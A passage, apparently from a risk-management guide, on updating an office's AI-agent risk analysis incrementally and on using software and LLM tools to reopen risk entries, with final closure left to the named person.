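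Repeating only the affected part of the analysis saves a lot of time. If a team with 20 risks adds one more, it has 20 new pairs to consider, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at ten minutes each. Starting again would mean considering 210 pairs, which takes 35 hours. The saving depends on an accurate list of what each risk relies on. An error in that list could cause the team to miss a pair for years, which is another reason for the annual reading.

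Software can reduce the work further. A simple program can compare the agents' settings with the inventory and reopen any entry that mentions a changed part. An LLM can then suggest new threats and combinations. AgentLens, for example, is quick enough to run after every release.

The tests of such tools described earlier covered only new analyses, however. Updating an old analysis also requires the tool to detect when an earlier reason is no longer true. An LLM that reads the office's files would miss instructions that managers gave the telephone clerks in a meeting. It could also reopen so many entries that the team starts closing them by habit, which is the problem the office already has with its approvers. Reopening an entry needlessly takes a few minutes, while failing to reopen one can leave a serious risk in place, so the office should let software reopen entries freely and count how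 many turn out to matter. Only the person named on an entry should close it or accept the remaining risk.
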